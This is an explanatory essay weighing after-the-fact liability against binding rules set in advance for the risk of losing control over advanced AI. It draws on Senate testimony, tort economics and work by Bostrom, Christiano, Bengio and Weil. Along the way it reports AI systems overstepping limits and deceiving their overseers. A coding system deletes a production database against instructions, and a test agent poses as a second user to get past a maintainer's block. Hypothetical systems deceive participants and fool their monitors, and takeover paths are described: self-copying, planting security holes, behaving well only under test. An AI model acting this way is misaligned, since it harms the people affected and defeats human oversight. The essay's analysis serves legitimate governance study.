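# Why correcting AI harms after the fact may be too late: the case for acting before loss of control over advanced AI

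## Remedies after harm, rules before it, and loss of control

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus about how the law should treat artificial intelligence. Several senators wanted a new agency to license AI systems. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was doubtful because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He suggested that Congress instead give anyone harmed by AI the right to sue in federal court, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that this would be too slow for many of the things he cared about, since litigation "can take a decade or more". Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion. The exchange appears in the official record,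 the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, and *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted it in September 2026, after a new dispute over liability broke out.

The two men were partly addressing different questions, and both can be right. Marcus was concerned with the years between a harm and a judgment, while Hawley was thinking of what a company does before any harm, when its lawyers work out what a judgment would cost. A few minutes earlier, Marcus had remarked that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk, which poses the hardest problem for both positions. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. If that went far enough, there might be nobody left to sue, to pay or to enforce a judgment, so some people conclude that binding rules have to come first. To judge their argument,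 one has to know what the ordinary remedies need in order to work.

### What the law does after a harm

An after-the-fact (or "ex post") remedy is a legal response that follows a harm or a breach. The most familiar is a suit for damages under tort law, which lets injured people make claims against whoever injured them. Compensatory damages make up for the harm, such as repair bills, lost wages and hospital costs. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter.

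In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains the economic purpose of those extra damages. A wrongdoer who sometimes escapes liability will expect to pay less than the harm, and higher damages can correct for that. If the chance of being held liable is *q* and the harm is *h*, damages of *h*/*q* make the expected payment equal *h*. If victims can trace a polluter only one time in four, the polluter should pay four times the harm when they do.

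A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if no one was hurt, and a prosecutor can seek criminal penalties, including prison for individuals. In an interview with Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who once investigated companies for the New York attorney general, said such cases begin when the authorities hear of something like a car crash and try to find out what happened, without waiting for complete evidence. She regards dissolution as the most powerful sanction for companies that repeatedly break the law.

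All of this depends on conditions so ordinary that people seldom list them. A suit for damages requires a living claimant, who may be a surviving relative, and a defendant who can be identified and can pay. It also requires proof that the defendant caused the harm, and a working court with officers to enforce its judgments. In a fine or a prosecution, the state takes the claimant's place, and a prison sentence does not depend on the defendant's wealth, but someone must still find the defendant and prove the case in a working court.

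These conditions can fail even when the harm is far from catastrophic. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. They add that a company can pay out only what it has (lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof"), that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability when the sums become enormous, and that a final judgment may come years or even decades after the claim.

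Courts use two main standards to decide who pays for harm. Under negligence, defendants are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message has to pay, but one who was sober, slow and attentive may owe nothing. Under strict liability, defendants are liable even if they took reasonable care. A quarry that cracks a neighbour's wall with explosives has to pay for the wall, however carefully it set the charges.

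Shavell's model shows why strict liability and negligence can lead to the same precautions. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a season of blasting at a quarry has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. Blasting mats costing $3,000 halve the chance, which brings the total to $8,000. Another $4,000 of precautions would cut the chance only to 3% and bring the total back to $10,000. A strictly liable quarry pays for both precautions and damage, so it buys the mats and stops there. Under negligence, if the court treats the mats as reasonable care, the quarry also buys them, because $3,000 is less than the $10,000 it would expect to pay in damages without them.

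The rules differ in who bears the remaining $5,000 of expected damage. Under negligence the neighbours do, so the quarry has reason to blast more often than it would if it paid for everything. Negligence also requires the court to work out what reasonable care was and whether the firm took it, which strict liability does not.

In the United States, the duty of reasonable care already extends to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable for poor containment. Strict liability is less certain to apply, because courts apply it to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous and are slow to add to that list. Product liability, which mixes the two standards, might also apply, but most courts have so far declined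 to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to settle the point by classifying AI systems as products. In the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI systems to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue when it injures a child.

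Liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance compensates victims at a much lower cost, so the case for liability has to rest largely on the incentives it creates. In Shavell's simplest model, where courts make no mistakes, no one is ever found negligent because everyone takes due care to avoid it. Liability that works well therefore changes behavior before harm occurs, perhaps when a company decides whether to pay for another month of testing. To object to Hawley's proposal on the grounds that liability comes too late, a critic also has to show that the company will not expect to pay.

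### Rules set beforehand, and the cases in between

An "ex ante" rule imposes a duty before any harm occurs. It may be a standard for building or securing a product, a test the product must pass, or a licence the company needs before it can proceed. It may also give an official the power to order a halt. Such rules already exist alongside liability. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that the buyer of a bad ladder can sue its maker, but that there are also standards for making ladders. He wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences, as is done for nuclear power.

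Such rules still need penalties, but these follow a breach of the rule and don't have to wait for harm. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test before anyone is hurt, even if the company could never have paid for the accident the test was meant to prevent. Shavell counts this as a main advantage of regulation over liability, which works well only when injurers own assets roughly as large as the harm they might cause. But a regulator costs money every year, whether or not there is an accident, and has to know what to require. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a former attorney general of Connecticut, warned the witnesses that their companies would easily outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

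Much depends on when a rule takes effect. Marcus was concerned in 2023 with systems that reach 100 million people without outside review. Altman spoke of standards that a model must pass before training. The timing matters for loss of control because a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can run a model internally before releasing it to the public. The worm in the example above escapes during such internal use, so a licence required only for sale would have come too late to prevent it.

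Two legal tools fall between remedies after harm and rules before it. One is the injunction, a court order that forbids or compels an action, which a judge can issue before any harm has happened. A homeowner who learns that a quarry will blast beside her foundations next week can seek one without waiting for cracks to appear. She must persuade the judge that harm is likely and, in American courts, that money afterwards would not put it right. Judges thus already accept that damages cannot repair everything. Someone seeking an injunction over an unreleased AI model would have trouble showing that harm is likely, because the company that built the model holds most of the evidence about what it can do.

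The other is compulsory insurance, which the US Congress required for civilian nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An insurer who can observe how careful a firm is will charge a premium close to the expected harm. The quarry would therefore pay about $10,000 without the mats and $5,000 with them, and it would pay the difference this year instead of after an accident. Where the insurer cannot observe care, full cover weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Insurers also cap what they will pay, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, which leaves out the uninsurable catastrophe, a harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it, or that would stop the courts from working.

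### Degrees of lost control

People use "loss of control" for events of very different size. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies the term to risks that arise when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes. That incident arguably meets the EU definition but falls well short of the stricter one, since people regained control easily.

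Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put an economic figure on. They sorted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Their mildest class, "deviation", covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Their most severe class, "strict" loss of control, means human extinction. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control can fail at one level and hold at a higher one, so a company might lose control of a system while the society around it keeps control.

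A lawyer would distinguish remedies after harm, rules before it, and loss of control by asking who is left to bring a lawsuit, whom a court can reach, and what a court order could still achieve.

In a contained incident, such as the wiped database, a system does something its operators did not want and they stop it. Every ordinary remedy is still available, because the customer knows what happened, the company can be found and made to pay, records can show the cause, and the courts are open.

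Harm is harder to correct when a system persists outside its developer's control, for instance because copies of it run on machines the developer does not own. People may still be able to recover, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once containment relaxed, and that the worst recoverable cases might force governments to shut down power and production. Legal remedies would only partly work. Victims could sue if the courts were still functioning, but the damages might exceed everything the developer owns. Victims might also lack proof. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, caution that the most severe incidents may not be detectable or attributable to anyone. An injunction ordering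 the developer to switch the system off would not help, because the developer could not do so even if it wanted to.

If a loss of control is lasting, meaning that people cannot undo it, the ordinary remedies are unavailable. If everyone is dead, no one is left to bring a claim. Gruetzemacher points out, though, that an irreversible loss need not mean extinction; it might leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. There would then be many claimants, and perhaps working courts, but no court could enforce an order against the systems that held power, and a judgment against the developer would restore nothing that mattered. Control could also be lost gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control. If thousands of firms and agencies each handed over a little, no claimant could identify a single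 defendant or moment of harm.

A developer cannot know in advance which of these degrees a failure will reach. The same lapse in containment might take an afternoon to fix or might be impossible to fix, so a law that can be enforced only after small incidents could still influence the conduct that leads to large ones. People disagree about how much it would. Those who favor acting before control is lost argue that binding rules must already be in force when a company builds a system capable of causing a lasting loss, because no remedy will be available afterwards. Those who favor relying on liability argue that the prospect of paying damages may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions, a view the law professor Gabriel Weil put forward in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Those who favor waiting for evidence argue that governments do not yet know enough about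 the danger to write good rules and should keep their options open until they do.

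## The case for acting before control is lost

Writers who want binding rules before control is lost have made much the same argument since 2002, though few of them set it out step by step. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A remedy after harm needs a surviving claimant, a defendant who can pay, and a working court.
2. A lasting loss of control over AI could remove all three.
3. People usually learn to manage a dangerous technology from its accidents, and they cannot do that if the first large accident is final.
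4. The time between clear signs of danger and the irreversible step may be shorter than the time the law needs to respond.
5. Governments must therefore adopt binding rules before anyone builds a system that could cause such a loss.

The first premise describes how courts work and is hard to dispute. The next three concern AI, learning and time. They rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

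### How the courts could lose their reach

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024, describes how AI could escape human control. The problem can start in training, where developers often reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may end up pursuing the stand-in instead. A capable, autonomous system with the wrong goal could then gain people's trust, acquire money, influence officials and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do. AI assistants already write a substantial share of the world's code, so later systems could insert security holes and use them to take over the computers behind banks, supply chains and armed forces. The paper qualifies almost every step with "may" or "could" and gives no probability for the scenario as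 a whole.

Paul Christiano has estimated the probability of an AI takeover. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, and his figures are one expert's judgment about an event that has never happened.

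For the legal argument, his definition of a takeover matters more than his percentages. He means a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Since no court could enforce an order against such systems, the second premise claims more than the argument needs. Remedies would fail even if claimants, a solvent developer and open courts all survived. (Whether companies would take care beforehand, for fear of damages they could never pay in full, is a separate question about incentives.)

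### Learning when the first failure is final

The claim about learning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle fires, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, and even the worst of those disasters left enough survivors to do better next time. An existential catastrophe allows no next time, so people cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom wrote that precautions must be "sufficiently right the first time" and admitted that few institutions can manage this.

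Negligence law depends heavily on trial and error, because courts work out what reasonable care means partly from earlier accidents. A catastrophe that ended this process would leave nobody to bring a claim and no precedent for later cases.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same reasoning to AI. He argued that developers can run as many experiments as they like on weak systems, but sooner or later someone will run a system able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Their methods for giving it the right goals have to work on that "first critical try". He also doubted that methods that worked on weak systems would keep working on strong ones.

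Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that developers must succeed on the first critical try but argued that they can learn something beforehand. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, and can study deception in systems too weak to do much with it. Later events partly support him. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from Christiano's Toronto lecture. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked the agent, it posed as a second user to vouch for the code. The researchers were able to study what went wrong afterward.

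This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because trial and error can teach a great deal about every system except the first one able to cause a lasting loss. Christiano also thought that an AI company could probably sell valuable products without having solved the problem of control. A builder whose bridge falls down has to change the design or lose customers, but an AI company may not have to act on what it learns from experience. In his view, this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific one only slightly harder. If he is right, a binding rule would have to put the same pressure on AI companies that failed products put on companies in other industries.

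### How much warning there would be

The fourth premise compares how long people would have between clear signs of danger and the irreversible step with how long lawmakers take to respond. Nobody has measured the first. Bengio and colleagues compare AI to climate change, which took decades to confront, and say that for AI "decades could be too long". Christiano wrote in 2022 that there might be no "fire alarm", because experts would probably not agree about the danger until systems that posed it already existed. In November 2026 he told Patel that the once hypothetical risk was now severe over the next six to 12 months, and that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice things going wrong and respond. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results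 that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

Others expect people to respond in time. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but thought humanity more likely to rally as the risk grew. They reply that policymakers in Washington often tell them the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry regularly say regulation will fix the problem. These are anecdotes from two campaigners, but if they are typical, each group is relying on work that the other is not doing.

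One can accept the fourth premise without supporting strict rules today. Bengio and colleagues propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Legislators would do the slow work of drafting and debate in advance. Such a law would still be binding before the harm, as the conclusion requires, and would impose little burden if the dangerous systems never arrived. It would depend on measuring capability well, which they call an unsolved problem. Current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out.

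Developers might not hold back voluntarily, even if all four premises are true. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies face strong pressure to outpace their rivals and do not bear the consequences when harm spreads thinly across society. The title borrows Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt proposes that regulators anticipate large-scale harm, try several kinds of rule at once, and give worst cases extra weight in cost-benefit analysis.

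### Losing control without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI system escaping or seizing anything. Companies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could influence them by striking or voting. As AI systems take over the work, institutions need people less, and people lose that influence. The losses also reinforce one another. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to voters, and those firms have more money to spend on shaping its laws.

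People could lose control of AI without any system plotting to take it. Bengio and colleagues warn of influence that people have "freely handed over" to AI. Companies, governments and armed forces may have to use AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks to avoid losing out to competitors that do.

A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI agents because its rivals have cut costs that way has probably committed no legal wrong. The same goes for the insurer, the newspaper and the government ministry that follow in the next few years. Eventually people may be unable to take these decisions back from AI, even though the courts are open and every company involved is solvent. A lawsuit would then fail even though all the conditions in the first premise hold, because a claimant could not point to a breach.

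Testing each model before release might not help much either. Every model used by banks, newspapers and ministries could pass a safety test, because the danger comes from how much society has handed over to all of them together. A useful rule would have to limit the roles that institutions give to AI, and Bengio and colleagues include restrictions on autonomy "in key societal roles" among the powers governments should prepare. Kulveit's version makes a weaker case for urgency than a sudden takeover does, because legislators might have years to act. But no single event would make the need to act obvious, and meanwhile the people who had gained most from automation would be gaining influence over the legislature.

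### Forbid such systems, or license them

"Binding rules" can mean two different things. On the strong view, nobody may build systems capable of a lasting takeover until someone can show that they are safe. On the moderate view, developers may go ahead if they pass tests and hold a licence, and governments can halt them.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, the other *Science* paper, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) take the strong view of long-term planning agents. An agent that plans far ahead to obtain some reward will usually do better if nobody can switch it off or take the reward away, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. If it is capable enough to recognise a test, it also has an incentive to behave well during the test, so the examiner learns little from a good result. A test that gave it a real opportunity to take over would be more informative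 but might cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build such agents beyond a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want an international halt to all development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their view, no country can win a race to build it while the technical problem of controlling it is unsolved.

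Bengio and colleagues are the main proponents of the moderate view. They want outside auditors to have access to frontier models from the start of development. They would also require developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument of the kind that aircraft and medical-device makers use, to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. For the most capable systems, they want governments to be ready to require licences and to halt development when worrying abilities appear. They also want courts to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, with lawsuits as a supplement to rules. Kolt's article, which combines regulatory strategies, also belongs in this group.

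Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell co-wrote both *Science* papers. Their positions are consistent because the proposed ban covers only one class of agent, and the longer paper says that extreme measures would be necessary if safety proved too difficult. The two views may also be close in practice. If developers bear the burden of proof and no known method can meet it, an honest licensing authority will refuse every application, which amounts to a ban until the science improves. The disagreement is then mostly about whether anyone can design a test that a dangerous system could not pass by behaving well while being tested.

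Some of the most prominent voices in 2026 fall between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, proposes roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as a way to buy time to solve the control problem. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Constantin reports that Christiano admits few people share this view, and that he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Such a pause would be voluntary, though Wells reports that Christiano also hopes governments will slow development.

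### Whether the argument would justify banning anything

Bostrom's own examples show why somemight worry that this reasoning could justify too many bans. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. His list of possible catastrophes also includes the chance that we live in a computer simulation that someone will switch off. If any imaginable catastrophe could justify a ban, governments could forbid gene therapy, particle physics and much else.

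If an imaginable catastrophe is enough to rule out developing AI, it is also enough to rule out a ban, since halting AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including regulation, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them.

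Sunstein proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle. Where an activity might lead to catastrophe and nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, regulators should lean towards the option whose worst case is least bad. They must also consider that option's drawbacks, including any new dangers it would create. To answer the charge of overbreadth, defenders of early AI rules also need a threshold of plausibility, under which a danger counts only if someone can give a credible account of how it would come about.

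Particle accelerators show how such a threshold can work. Physicists have speculated that a collision might create a small black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. Bostrom reports the reassuring answer that cosmic rays have long produced collisions at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach, and the Earth has survived them.

We have no comparable record to reassure us about AI systems more capable than people. The evidence that the danger is plausible is a described mechanism, some early failures that resemble parts of it, and the opinions of many researchers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to take precautions against human extinction by AI. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least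 as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but concedes that scientists have reached no consensus. This evidence falls well short of proof, but it is far more than anyone can offer for the risk of the simulation being switched off. A threshold high enough to exclude the AI risk would require something close to proof, which might come only from the catastrophe itself.

Christiano's estimate weakens the objection. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need a special principle for catastrophes to justify precaution, because no regulator would license an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of killing its passengers. If such numbers are guesswork, Sunstein's principle applies, since he designed it for deep uncertainty.

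The objection still limits the argument to systems for which someone can describe a credible path to a lasting loss of control. The argument gives no reason to license low-risk programs, such as those that recommend shoes. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and would scrutinize the few most powerful systems most heavily while protecting low-risk uses. Sunstein's concern about tradeoffs also counts more heavily against the strong view, since a ban could mean giving up cures and wealth for years. In response, Kokotajlo thinks the economy could double in size every year even under his slowdown. If he is roughly right, waiting would still leave people much richer, though a complete halt would be harder to defend on that ground.

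### Why failing remedies do not prove that rules would work

The five-step argument lacks the premise that rules can reduce the risk of a lasting loss of control. Even if lawsuits could do nothing about such a loss, rules might not help either. Let *p* be the probability of the loss without a particular rule and *r* the probability with it. Let *L* be the harm from the loss and *C* the burden of the rule, including the benefits people give up. The rule is worth having if (*p* − *r*)*L* is greater than *C*. The failure of remedies is a reason to think that lawsuits will not lower *p*, but *r* remains unknown.

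Advocates sometimes reply that *L* is so large that even a small reduction in risk would justify almost any burden. The arithmetic is correct, but the same enormous *L* would count against a badly designed rule that made *r* slightly larger than *p*. Whether a rule lowers the risk at all therefore matters more than the burdens it imposes.

Bostrom warned in 2013 that attempts by imperfect institutions to act on hypothetical dangers "can easily backfire". Leaders might use speculative threats to excuse aggression, build oppressive security agencies or restrict civil liberties, which could increase existential risk overall. International rules could also fail because one state that carried on could undo the restraint of all the others. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a policy of not building powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed, even when the stakes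 were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller.

Whether a rule could work depends partly on whether officials have something physical to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware meets this need. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Officials can detect these sites and measure their computing power, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. A government could therefore enforce a limit on training before any harm occurred, whereas a court might have nothing comparable to seize after a takeover.

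But Sastry and colleagues also list ways such controls could fail or do harm. Better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, and companies may evade the limits or move elsewhere. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and control over chips could concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using these controls only for risks that justify setting rules in advance, which is closer to the moderate view than to a general suspicion of AI.

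Theft is a more immediate problem. Christiano told Patel that if companies built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or the techniques behind it. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. After a theft, the developer might obey an order to halt while the thief carried on. Bengio and colleagues would require security that can withstand foreign state hackers. There is a good case for putting that requirement first, because without it a government could not rely on its power to halt development.

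## The case for relying on liability

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University in New York, thinks nobody yet knows what safety rules should require of developers of the most capable AI systems. The leading companies' own safety researchers cannot say how to make such systems reliable, and he doubts that an agency with less information would do better. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that the law make developers pay for the risks they create and leave them to find ways of reducing those risks. Weil would use other policies, including some safety rules, to fill the gaps that liability leaves.

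### Making developers bear the risk

A developer collects the revenue from its model, but if the model helps terrorists build a bioweapon, strangers suffer most of the loss. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay it. Customers harmed by a company can put some pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere, but strangers can't, as Weil pointed out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

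Governments often tax pollution. A ton of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so it makes sense to charge emitters for each ton. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. No tax office could work out how much a given training run adds to the danger, but when an AI system does harm, investigators will often be able to trace the harm to a developer, so charging the developer for it makes more sense than a tax.

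Liability also works without agreement on how dangerous AI is. Some researchers expect a catastrophe soon, while others think the fear is overblown. A legislature that compromises between the two views may write rules that are too weak if the first group is right and needlessly costly if the second is. Under strict liability, a company that believes its model is harmless can release it, and will pay little if it is right. The decision to release also rests with the people who know most about the model. They have seen the test results, know which safeguards users have already broken, and can change the design in ways that no regulator would think to require.

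In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil favors strict liability because he expects negligence law to require too little of developers. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil predicts that courts would treat AI the same way. If a company ran all the standard tests and someone then broke through its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. It would therefore have little reason to look for safeguards better than the industry's usual ones. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the scam regardless, so any new safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented would save the company money.

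Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, shows how this might work for AI agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did so well that a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims must prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

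### Damages for a near miss

In a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil agreed with the idea but thought the details could not work. Anthropic would have made developers liable only if their precautions fell short of best practice, although it described best practices in AI safety as a subject of original research. It would also have imposed liability only after a catastrophe, when there might be nobody left to bring a claim. Weil points out that even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to guard against a higher toll.

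His solution is to charge developers for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug and has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. It also fools the less capable but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

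The people who deployed the system did not intend this. A system that better understood its situation might have behaved well until it could escape human control. This one revealed its misalignment over something much smaller, perhaps because its goals were narrow. Weil argues that its deployers could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in the less harmful way. They exposed everyone to the larger danger, and he thinks they should pay for that as well as for the injuries.

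Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so the court adds that amount in punitive damages. Each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

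A company that could never pay $1 trillion might be able to pay $2 billion, and if it foresaw such a verdict it would have reason to spend heavily on avoiding one. (As with Shavell's polluter, the damages would have to be higher if such a deployment did not always lead to a lawsuit.)

The award depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that put the risk at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil calls the problem formidable and wants technical researchers to develop better ways of estimating such risks. But he points out that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict a rule should be, and they must make it before anything has gone wrong. A jury could examine a failed system and question experts from both sides.

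He is probably right that juries would know more than regulators, but near-miss damages weaken the claim that liability can work without agreement about the danger. After a near miss, a court must not only value the injuries, as it would after an ordinary accident, but also estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 before the accident may still disagree widely in court.

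Current law would also make such awards difficult. Plaintiffs who want punitive damages generally have to prove malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to approve punitive damages that far exceed the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that the economic purpose of punitive damages is to correct for weak deterrence, which has nothing to do with malice, and that state courts or legislatures could change the requirement to prove malice or recklessness. The limit on large multiples may be harder to change, because judges base it partly on the constitutional right to due process.

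### Why Weil wants a statute and an underwriter

Courts could take many years to establish strict liability and near-miss damages case by case, leaving developers to guess what they might have to pay. Weil therefore wants legislators to settle both rules before the first big cases arise, and he warns readers not to mistake his argument for a defense of judge-made law. Legislators would have to act early under his plan, much as they would to pass a safety standard, but they would decide what developers pay for harm rather than how developers must prevent it.

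A clear price does not help if a company misjudges the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be those that have most underestimated the danger.

Weil would address this through compulsory liability insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase. Before deploying a model, the developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, presumably in part by showing that the system was safe. Otherwise, it would have to persuade its investors to set aside enough capital to cover the losses. If it could do neither, it could not deploy the model. The insurer should judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, because it would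 lose money on a bad risk and gain nothing from the model being released first. The developer would also start paying for the risk immediately, through its premiums.

Weil admits that this is something of a hybrid between liability and regulation. It would work much like a licence, except that an insurance company would decide who received one. Regulators would still have to estimate in advance the greatest harm each system was likely to cause in order to set the required cover. The requirement Weil describes takes effect at deployment, so a developer could run a dangerous model inside the company without a policy unless the statute counted internal use as deployment.

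Insurers may also be unable to offer enough cover. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report co-written by staff of a Japanese insurance company, favors both compulsory cover and near-miss damages. But it warns that losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example from the failure of an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, may push the limits of what anyone can insure. Insurers also usually rely on claims arriving more or less independently, and if many businesses build on a handful of models, a flaw in one model could cause failures in many places at once.

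### What nuclear insurance can teach

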